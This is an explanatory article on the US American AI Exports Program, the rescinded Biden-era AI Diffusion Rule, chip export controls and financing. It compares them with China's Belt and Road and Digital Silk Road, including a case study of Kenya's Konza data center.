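# The American AI Exports Program and the comparison with China's Belt and Road

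## What did the July 2025 order set up, and what did it replace?

President Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program on July 23, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14320. Under the program, the US Commerce Department picks groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete set of American AI technology, and US officials promote those offers abroad. Ten weeks earlier, the department had dropped a rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Supporters and critics often describe the program as Washington's answer to China's Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure program that Beijing announced in 2013, and to its digital arm, the Digital Silk Road.

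### Stacks, licenses and lenders

People in the industry call the layers of technology needed to run AI a "stack". The program's web page, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, lists five layers. The first is hardware, meaning data centers with their cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking equipment; the executive order also puts cloud services here. The other four are the tools that collect, clean and label data, the AI models, the security measures that protect all this, and the applications that end users such as hospitals or tax offices see. A "full-stack package" covers all five.

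The US government controls the chips most tightly. To ship a controlled product to certain countries or buyers, a company needs an export license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau justified the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying that a hostile state with enough advanced chips can train and run models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an uneven but steady expansion of these controls since October 2022, aimed at companies headquartered in China.

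In 2023 the Biden administration extended the license requirement to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or building data centers there through shell companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The requirement did not cover renting, because the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the cloud is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau narrowed that position only in November 2026.

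Public money for exports comes mainly from two agencies. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to, insures and invests in projects abroad. *Promoting the Stack*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reported that EXIM had used $34.1 billion of the $135 billion in loans it could have outstanding, and that DFC had $11 billion left under its $60 billion ceiling. The institute judged that even if both agencies put everything into AI, they would not greatly enlarge the pool of finance already available to American companies.

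### The AI Diffusion Rule

In mid-January 2025, Biden's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have kept essentially free access, while adversaries would have remained barred. Most countries would have been in a middle tier, where each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington.

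The 50,000 figure is approximate because the bureau set the caps in "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, as it explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau planned to track each country's total on a public dashboard.

Companies could avoid the country caps by becoming a "validated end user". A single approval would have let a large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft install chips in most of the world. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the company would have had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States, and place no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company from the middle tier, such as the Emirati firm G42, could apply for a national version of the status, and its chips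 would then not have counted against its country's cap. The rule also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of very powerful closed models, though no model at the time reached the threshold. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The government justified the rule mostly on security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. There was also an administrative case for a general rule. Before G42 got its Nvidia chips, American officials had spent months negotiating with the company, which sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Officials considered this a success but did not want to negotiate every deal worldwide the same way. Gina Raimondo,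 then Commerce Secretary, promised "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" in a statement carried in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*.

The rule also had supporters outside the administration. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. In April, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), were still arguing for a narrower version, with caps for countries that might overtake the United States, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and easy access to small quantities for others.

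Chip and cloud companies fought the rule hard. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, argued that America had succeeded in computing because the government had stayed out of the sale of mainstream computers. Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea." Some of this was self-interest, as the Carnegie Endowment observed, but the companies also had a strategic argument. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* makes it most directly, arguing that customers in the middle tier, unsure of their supply, would turn to China, and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector."

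Biden's officials replied that countries that disliked the American terms would have no other source of advanced chips, at least for a while. China could not meet its own demand for them, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips. So the two sides disagreed less about aims than about how soon Chinese suppliers could fill the orders that American suppliers had to refuse.

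Partner governments minded the ranking itself. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, from Portugal to Poland, were in the middle tier. In *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the European Parliament complained that this split the single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk." In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, analysts at the Polish Institute of International Affairs feared for Poland's digital strategy and expected fewer data centers from foreign cloud companies. India was also in the middle tier. The practical effect on most of these countries would have been small, since few of them planned data centers big enough to hit a cap, but second-class status was still an irritant.

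On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites both sets of objections as reasons: the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of downgraded countries. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

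The repeal took eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure during that time which parts of the rule still applied. The bureau, which had never enforced the rule, rescinded it on November 19, 2026. It kept a few technical provisions and added new chip controls in the same document.

Officials had already shelved the AI Diffusion Rule before the July 2025 order, so the order did not strictly replace it, and the older license requirements stayed in force. The order shifted the emphasis from rationing American AI abroad to selling it. IAPS sees the program as an alternative to Biden's framework, one "focused entirely on export promotion." Others had proposed combining promotion with controls. Early in 2025, *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that Washington should finance computing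 infrastructure, training and technical help in important foreign markets while keeping its controls on China.

### Executive Order 14320

Trump's stated aims in the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), were to have the world adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models, and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries." The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to establish the program and had to issue a public call for proposals from consortia of companies.

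Each proposal had to cover all five layers of the stack and state how much of the hardware is made in the United States. It also had to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal support the companies wanted, and comply with export controls. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

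Michael Kratsios, who heads that White House office, said the program requires the whole stack because foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, get lost among the American industry's many products, while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey packages. IAPS found the choice a little odd, since the administration also wants allies to build on American technology, and a buyer who takes everything from chips to applications has little left to build. Companies also seldom build data centers for a list of applications fixed in advance. But a country that buys American chips in a package with American models is less likely to run Chinese models on them.

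The order creates no fund of its own. Trump told the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body chaired by the Secretary of State, to coordinate financing tools that agencies already had. These are EXIM's loans and loan guarantees; DFC's equity investments, co-financing, credit guarantees and political risk insurance; and the US Trade and Development Agency's technical assistance and feasibility studies. Agencies are to use them "to the maximum extent permitted by law," but the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations," so it depends on what Congress has voted.

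### The April 2026 call for proposals

The Department of Commerce (2026) opened the call for proposals on April 1, 2026 and closed it on June 30. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the detailed rules for pre-set consortia, one of two kinds. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers all five layers and needs no particular buyer when it applies. US officials put its package on a "menu" that they show to foreign governments and companies. An on-demand consortium forms around one deal and has to supply only the layers that deal requires. The department left the rules for on-demand consortia for later.

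A consortium can have any legal form and any number of members, and a company may join several consortia. For each layer, the largest supplier by value must be a member. One member, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and represents the group. It must be an American company that has its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. An American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be the anchor member.

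The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting inputs, assembly and related services. It may still approve a proposal that falls short of that share or reject one that meets it.

For an AI model to qualify, the department requires American persons or entities to own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to it. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. This exception does not cover models from developers in "countries of concern", a category from the 2026 defense authorization act that includes China.

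Companies based in a country of concern, or majority-controlled by such a country or its nationals, cannot take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. The hardware rules are slightly less strict. Consortia must disclose any hardware-layer products from such companies, which suggests that a Chinese component deep in the supply chain would be reviewed rather than automatically barred.

The one exception for foreign companies is that, in "exceptional cases," the Commerce Secretary can accept a package in which a foreign company, called a National Champion Enterprise, is the main hardware supplier or provides the models. The package must be for the company's home country. A French developer could supply the models in a package for France, but this exception would not let it do so for Morocco. The anchor member must still be American, and the ban on countries of concern still applies.

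The department promised to check each proposal for completeness within about two weeks and then decide within 60 days. It set no limit on the number of packages and no scoring formula. Officials judge whether a package serves the national interest by weighing the aims of the order, security risks and cybersecurity quality. Applicants also had to name their foreign competitors in each target market, and the department favors markets where American support could influence whether a buyer chooses American technology or technology from a country of concern.

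### What designation brings

The department calls its approval of a package "designation". A designated package gets one or more of the benefits below if US officials find that this is in the national interest.

| Area | What designation can bring | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Introductions to foreign officials, support in specific deals, a place at official events | Any particular form of advocacy, or that the buyer will choose the package |
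| Export licenses | Priority review of license applications linked to a deal | Approval of a license |
| Financing | Priority referral to agencies such as EXIM and DFC | Loans, insurance or any other federal support |

The agencies that receive a referral apply their own lending standards, and the department can still back a rival consortium or a company outside the program. Faster licensing may be the most valuable of the three benefits. IAPS expected the program to appeal mainly to companies selling to countries for which chips need a license, and was unsure what it would add where companies can ship without one.

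The government now calls the program the American SI Exports Program. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government usage, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents. The National AI Center, which took in the proposals, is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and the chips and software in these packages need not have such abilities. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

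## What are the Belt and Road and the Digital Silk Road, and why is the program compared with them?

Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) in 2013. Under that name, Chinese companies build railways, ports, power plants and factories abroad, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Two of the main lenders, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), are "policy banks", which exist to carry out government plans. Big state-owned commercial banks, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Bank of China, also lend. Countries join by signing a cooperation agreement with China, and about 150 have one.

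### Size and lending

The largest figures for the Belt and Road are totals of contracts and investments, not loans. Nedopil (2026), in *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1*, counts $1.539 trillion since 2013, of which $926 billion is construction contracts and the rest investment. Under a construction contract, a customer pays a Chinese company for work, and a rich customer may not need a Chinese loan to do so. The total also includes any sizable Chinese deal in a member country, even if neither government considers it part of the Belt and Road.

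By this measure the initiative is growing. New deals totaled $126.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier first half. They included a $10 billion steel project in Egypt and an $8 billion railway contract in the United Arab Emirates. Private companies accounted for 48 percent of the value, up from 13 percent in 2020. Nedopil's "technology" category came to $17 billion, but it includes grid batteries and green ammonia plants, so it is a poor measure of digital projects.

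Loans are counted separately, and AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, keeps the most detailed count. Using its data, *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese state lenders and donors committed $2.2 trillion worldwide from 2000 to 2023. Infrastructure loans to Belt and Road countries totaled $249 billion from 2014 to 2023, only 20 percent of all Chinese overseas lending in those years.

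Whether Chinese lending has fallen since its peak depends on which borrowers are counted. Commitments to developing countries peaked at almost $136 billion in 2016, according to VOA's *China Lent $1.34 Trillion from 2000-2021*, and had fallen to about $80 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing learns from belt and road mistakes*. But AidData's *China's massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course* puts lending to all countries, including rich ones, at about $140 billion in 2023. Borrowers in upper-middle-income and high-income countries received 76 percent of that year's total, up from 12 percent in 2000.

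Infrastructure has also fallen from three quarters of the loan portfolio to less than a quarter, while Chinese banks have lent more to rescue borrowers in financial trouble. Policy banks used to finance construction on their own, often with a guarantee from the host government. Many projects now borrow from groups of lenders, some of them non-Chinese. In Egypt, for example, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development is backing battery projects that Chinese contractors are building.

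### The Digital Silk Road

Beijing launched the Digital Silk Road in 2015. It covers undersea and overland cables, mobile networks, data centers, cloud services and "smart city" systems such as traffic sensors and surveillance cameras. Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) write in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a study for CNAS, that there is no official master plan to consult. Chinese officials and companies now seldom use the name, because a link to a state program became a liability abroad.

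In practice, the central government sets broad priorities and companies decide most of the rest. Some companies have put the Digital Silk Road label on projects they had already started, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Chilukuri and Scanlon describe the result as "state enabled" rather than state directed.

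Huawei and ZTE supply equipment for mobile networks. Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, works in more than 170 countries and also builds data centers and sells cloud services. Alibaba Cloud, part of the e-commerce group Alibaba, competes with Huawei in renting out computing power and storage. In *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), retired US ambassador Stephen Lang attributes Huawei's and ZTE's low prices to their home market. Chinese mobile users outnumber American ones by more than four to one, and Beijing limited competition for their custom, so the two companies could grow large at home and then undercut rivals abroad.

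Chinese companies increasingly sell networks, data centers and applications together, and work with the policy banks to arrange financing. This bundle, which DFRLab calls a "Chinese tech stack", is the part of the Digital Silk Road that most resembles an American full-stack package.

### One project from start to finish: Konza

Kenya's national data center is one of the better documented projects. It is in Konza Technopolis, a planned city southeast of Nairobi that the Kenyan government began building in 2013. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, Huawei and Kenya's technology ministry proposed the center together in 2017 and signed a contract that June. Huawei was to supply the data center, a government cloud, a smart traffic system and a public safety network.

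In April 2019, almost two years after the contract, China Eximbank agreed to lend the Kenyan government 1.225 billion yuan, then about 17 billion Kenyan shillings, to pay Huawei. The interest rate is fixed at 2 percent, with a 0.5 percent commitment fee. Kenya has 19.5 years to repay, including a seven-year grace period. AidData calculates that these terms make more than half of the loan equivalent to a gift. Chinese banks rarely lend so cheaply now. The gift share of their overseas lending as a whole was 1.4 percent in 2023, Parks and colleagues estimate.

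The bank paid Huawei directly. Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, objected that the bank could not produce documents to support 4.4 billion shillings of these payments, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*.

Huawei finished the first phase of the data center in July 2020. Kenya had planned to complete the wider project by June 2022, but three years later it was 92 percent complete, according to the Konza Technopolis Development Authority's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). The authority, a Kenyan state corporation, runs the center and formally took over its equipment in June 2025. Gathungu's list of unresolved problems includes unused virtual desktops; the contract had provided for 23,000 virtual desktops.

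The Kenyan state must repay the loan however much the center earns, and so far the center does not earn enough to cover its running costs. In the year to June 2025, it took in 127 million shillings and spent 188 million. A year's interest on the full loan would be about 340 million shillings even at the 2019 exchange rate. Kenya's first repayment was due on March 31, 2026, and the last is due in September 2038.

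The number of clients rose 27.6 percent to 171 in 2025, but cloud revenue fell because client institutions had not paid their bills, according to Mwanaspoti's *Konza Technopolis revenue falls 20pc despite rising investment* (2026). Kenya's government now wants a private investor to expand the Konza data center, run it for a fixed period and then hand it back. Officials approved the proposal for a feasibility review in December 2025, according to TechTrendsKE's *Konza's Data Centre Was Built for the State* (2026).

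### China's AI diplomacy

DFRLab writes that since 2023 the Digital Silk Road has moved from cables and data centers toward training, technical standards and the rules for AI. The most visible result is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning that AI could become a "monopoly". On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterward.

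WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the United Nations, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. It was still settling its leadership and internal rules in the summer, so it is too early to judge what it will do.

China's AI training programs are further along. China held two AI workshops, in September 2024 and May 2025, for participants from nearly 80 countries and international organizations. At the Shanghai conference, it offered developing countries another 5,000 training places, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). China is also setting up AI application centers for work with partner countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models.

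Chinese officials present all this as help for countries that AI would otherwise leave behind. Mi (2025), in *BRI meets AI*, an opinion piece in the state-run *China Daily*, argues that a few countries hold most of the computing power and skilled people, and that some Western governments make the gap worse with "technological blockades". China's answer is to build infrastructure, train officials and share models, on the principle that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. DFRLab adds two motives that Mi leaves out. Chinese technology companies have more capacity than they can use at home and limited access to rich markets, and Beijing wants a digital order that puts government control ahead of individual rights. These motives can easily coexist with a wish to help, since a training course can be useful to a Zambian official and also increase Huawei's sales.

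### Earlier American answers

The United States has sought a response to the Belt and Road for years. In November 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States, Japan and Australia launched the Blue Dot Network. The network certifies infrastructure projects that meet standards for quality, openness and environmental protection, to help them attract private investors. It does not lend money, and it took more than four years to get a permanent secretariat, at the OECD in Paris.

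Build Back Better World was far more ambitious. President Biden and the other leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, announced it in June 2021 and said it would help meet the developing world's need for more than $40 trillion of infrastructure by 2035. It had financed very little when the leaders relaunched it a year later as the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment.

The partnership set a target of $600 billion over five years for the whole G7, of which the American share was $200 billion. Chilukuri and Scanlon found that by October 2025 the United States had mobilized a tenth of the full target, or about $60 billion, which is less than a third of the American share. Such totals normally include private money.

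AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot* found that the G7 countries together fell behind China in aid and official credit in the early years of the Belt and Road, but later outspent it. But little of the American money helped to sell digital equipment. Lang says that EXIM and DFC have not made a significant difference in that market since the Clean Network, Trump's first-term campaign against Chinese telecom suppliers.

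### Three versions of the comparison

The July 2025 order refers to "adversaries" but doesn't mention China or the Belt and Road. The comparison comes mostly from people explaining or defending the program. They make three claims that are easily confused, though any one could be true without the others: that Washington is copying China's method, that American and Chinese companies want the same markets, and that Washington wants the same kind of influence as Beijing.

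One reason for the comparison is the claim that the American program uses the same method as China's. Among officials, Michael Kratsios of the White House comes closest to this claim when he argues that American companies need simple packages because Chinese companies already sell them. In the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026), Matthew Rose, an executive at the software company Snowflake, describes the Chinese offer as "affordable, fully integrated, and financed" and urges American companies to arrive with a complete, financed offer of their own. Parks and colleagues say that G7 governments in general now compete with China "via mimicry rather than differentiation", by cutting aid, lending on commercial terms and buying stakes in foreign infrastructure, but they are writing about public finance as a whole, not AI exports.

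Chilukuri and Scanlon want the program to concentrate on important emerging markets, but say the answer is "not to mirror Beijing's government-driven approach". They still want more public money, one of the main ingredients of the Chinese model. They would quadruple DFC's lending authority to $240 billion and require EXIM to put at least half of its lending support into countering China and promoting advanced technology. Congress has since raised DFC's limit to $205 billion, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*.

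The least controversial of the three claims is that the United States and China are competing for **the same markets**. Lang sees Chinese cloud companies doing in Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East what Huawei and ZTE did with 5G mobile networks. Rose says buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa are choosing now or will choose soon. The program's rules also require applicants to name their foreign competitors in each target market.

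The comparison with 5G is limited because Western companies could not match Huawei's prices in 5G, whereas American companies today hold about 70 percent of the world cloud market and lead in AI. Chilukuri and Scanlon therefore think the United States has a better chance of winning this time, but only if it focuses on selected countries. They think trying to stop Chinese technology everywhere is bound to fail, and they list the Philippines, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt among the countries that matter most.

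One reason for the comparison is that both countries' programs could bring them influence abroad. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says the Digital Silk Road wins Beijing "hard and soft power", which would shrink if other countries adopted American AI. It expects American technical standards and values to spread with the technology. Cronin and Lai (2026), in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, see China's AI diplomacy as the successor to the Belt and Road and fear "lasting political leverage" over countries that build on Chinese systems. They would prefer the United States to respond with a different initiative, AI Spark, which they say should help countries become less dependent on anyone.

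Rose is more candid about how the influence would work. He writes that a country that runs its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American privacy and security standards by default, and that the choice becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place." He gives this as a reason to back the program, and later warns that switching costs rise for countries that build on Chinese systems.

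## Does the program work the way the Chinese initiatives do?

The American program mostly works differently. The Chinese initiatives rely on loans from state banks, while the American program has received hardly any public money so far. The programs differ less in who chooses the projects. The US government also has stronger legal powers after a sale than people usually assume when they contrast American openness with Chinese control.

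| | Belt and Road and Digital Silk Road | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|
| Money | State banks lend to foreign governments and companies | No fund of its own; two agencies can lend, and private companies pay for most projects |
| Direction | Beijing sets priorities, companies find projects, state banks decide what to fund | Companies choose markets and partners, Washington approves packages and chip exports |
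| Control after the sale | Loan terms, maintenance, software updates | Export licenses for chips and, since June 2026, orders about models |
| Dependence | Debt, plus reliance on Chinese equipment and standards | Little debt, but reliance on American chips, clouds and models |

### Money

Chinese state lenders committed about $140 billion abroad in 2023. In the 2025 fiscal year, EXIM approved $8.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). DFC committed $3.6 billion that year, down from $12.1 billion a year earlier, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026). The years and definitions don't match exactly, but the Chinese total is more than ten times that of the two American agencies combined.

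The gap is narrower for export credit, meaning government-backed finance that a buyer can use only for the lending country's goods. In its yearly report to Congress on foreign competitors, EXIM puts China's medium- and long-term export credit at about $23.5 billion in 2025 and its own at $5.1 billion. The Chinese agencies did not answer EXIM's request for data, so EXIM estimated China's figure from news reports and databases. That figure leaves out heavily subsidized loans like the one for Kenya's Konza data center.

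Only a small part of Chinese lending has gone to AI. DFRLab cites a count of 155 Chinese-financed projects that used or supported AI between 2000 and 2017, worth $4.5 billion in all. That count is old, and AidData counts $74 billion for all Digital Silk Road projects up to 2021. Still, the United States would not need to match the whole Belt and Road to compete in AI.

On paper, the American agencies now have plenty of room to lend. In December 2025 Congress renewed DFC's authority through 2031 and raised its ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion. DFC had $43.4 billion outstanding at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, which leaves about $160 billion. EXIM had used $34.8 billion of its $135 billion, which leaves about $100 billion more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raised its doubts about the two agencies' size before Congress increased DFC's ceiling.

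The rules on what DFC and EXIM may finance are a tighter limit. DFC can put at most 10 percent of its ceiling into high-income countries and can cover at most a quarter of a project's cost there, according to the Energy for Growth Hub. That restricts its use in the Gulf states and most of Europe. EXIM needs a "reasonable assurance of repayment" and follows an agreement among rich countries that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. China is not part of that agreement. When EXIM surveyed exporters, lenders and other users of its programs, 62 percent of the 58 who replied rated it less competitive than its foreign counterparts. Many of the respondents would gain from looser rules, but they also have experience trying to close deals under the current ones.

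EXIM has loosened some rules for AI. In May 2026 it launched ExportAI, since renamed ExportSI, and promised "potentially billions in financing" (EXIM 2026). For technology designated by the Commerce Department, the bank accepts more foreign content and requires less paperwork. EXIM estimates that counting some foreign content raises its support by about a third, but its page on the initiative lists no financed deals. Neither agency appears to have committed money to a designated package by early December 2026. EXIM did guarantee $66 million of US exports for a data center in Côte d'Ivoire, but the Congressional Research Service lists that guarantee among the bank's ordinary approvals.

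EXIM may also have to stop lending. Its charter expires on December 31, 2026, and *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Congress had still not decided whether to renew it as of December 1. If the charter lapses, the bank can manage its existing loans but generally can't approve new ones. EXIM says it has more than $71 billion of deals in preparation. From July 2015 to May 2019, the bank couldn't approve any large deal because it had too few board members. DFC couldn't back new projects for about two months in late 2025 because Congress let its authority expire. A foreign ministry planning a data center over several years has reason to consider the risk that US financing will be interrupted.

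American companies spend heavily on AI infrastructure, but most of the money stays in the United States, which weakens the argument that they are rich enough to make state lending unnecessary. The largest cloud companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). That is about five times what Chinese state lenders committed abroad, for all purposes, in 2023. Microsoft, for example, said in January 2025 that it would spend more than half of that fiscal year's planned $80 billion for AI data centers in the United States.

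The rest of the private capital goes mainly where customers can pay. In a rich country, that may be enough, because an American company can build a data center with its own money and rent computing power to local customers without anyone taking out a government loan. In a country with few paying customers, the company may not build at all. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) therefore advises concentrating public money on "swing markets" where private companies may invest too little, and using it only for exports that the market would not deliver. EXIM's rules also require it to supplement private lenders, not compete with them. So private capital weakens the case for state lending to the UAE or Germany, but hardly affects the case for lending to Kenya.

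### Direction

The usual view is that Chinese companies carry out a state plan and American companies go where they see a profit. The description of American companies is largely right. Under the Department of Commerce's call for proposals, companies pick their own target markets and business models. No official can order Microsoft to build in Nairobi, and EXIM and DFC mostly wait for companies to apply.

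The comparison is weaker on the Chinese side, because Beijing directs the Digital Silk Road only loosely. Between 2015 and 2019 the central government issued 21 plans related to the initiative, according to a dataset that DFRLab cites, but in 2021 alone China's provinces issued 42 documents of their own. Provinces and companies interpret Beijing's wishes to suit themselves. Tencent and Alibaba presented investments they were already making in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support. Chinese companies also compete with each other for the same customers, and some expand into countries outside the Belt and Road. Even at Konza, China Eximbank's loan came only after Huawei had signed its contract.

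Beijing's ownership of the banks does give it one strong means of direction. In 2017, after a run of failed projects and defaults, Chinese regulators imposed stricter risk rules on the policy banks. China's export credit peaked at about $39 billion in 2018 and then fell. EXIM found that state-owned companies meanwhile did more deals abroad in fields such as AI, chips and telecoms, about 50 a year from 2019 to 2025. It infers that Beijing at least tacitly reassigned the work. The timing fits, but companies that had lost easy credit might have done the same on their own. EXIM's count also includes Huawei, a private company.

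American officials decide which packages to promote and which chips may leave the country. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai, predicts that the standing consortia will become "government-backed, national-level AI export providers." That overstates the effect of designation, which guarantees neither money nor licenses. But a foreign buyer may well see a package on an official American list as a government offer.

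Washington's policies also conflict. In early March 2026, the press reported on a draft rule that would have required foreign governments to give security assurances, and buyers to invest in American AI, before the largest chip purchases. The administration withdrew the draft on March 13 and announced the next phase of the export program three days later. Then, on November 20, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He mentioned a planned center in Finland and admitted he had not yet told officials about the idea. The announcement gave no further details, and the threat may come to nothing. Taken literally, though, the tax would penalize the data centers that a full-stack package is supposed to include.

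### Conditions and control after the sale

The November 2026 chip rule affects both foreign buyers and their American suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced American chips they could not buy through data centers in other countries.

A company now needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if the company knows that the center will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to firms based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau decides case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

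The license requirement continues after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Jakarta buys its chips legally and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license. Centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The bureau also threatened to impose import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system on countries that tolerate evasion.

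The rule separately requires licenses for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Google can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The exemption has a security rationale, since American companies are easier to supervise, but it also favors renting from an American cloud over owning the hardware, which many governments want to do.

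For a buyer in one of these five countries, the program's offer of priority license review became more valuable in November, because the government had just created a new license requirement. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Commerce Department runs the export program, so the agency promoting the technology apparently did not decide how freely buyers could use it.

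Washington has also cut off access to models. On June 12, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government reversed the decision, and the models returned on July 1. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model itself.

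A security concern of this kind could justify a quick response, as they acknowledge. But the order applied equally to hostile hackers and to hospitals in allied countries. They expect foreign governments to conclude that access to American AI can disappear overnight. They point to Z.ai, a Chinese company that released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model long before June 12, so the order can explain only the advertising.

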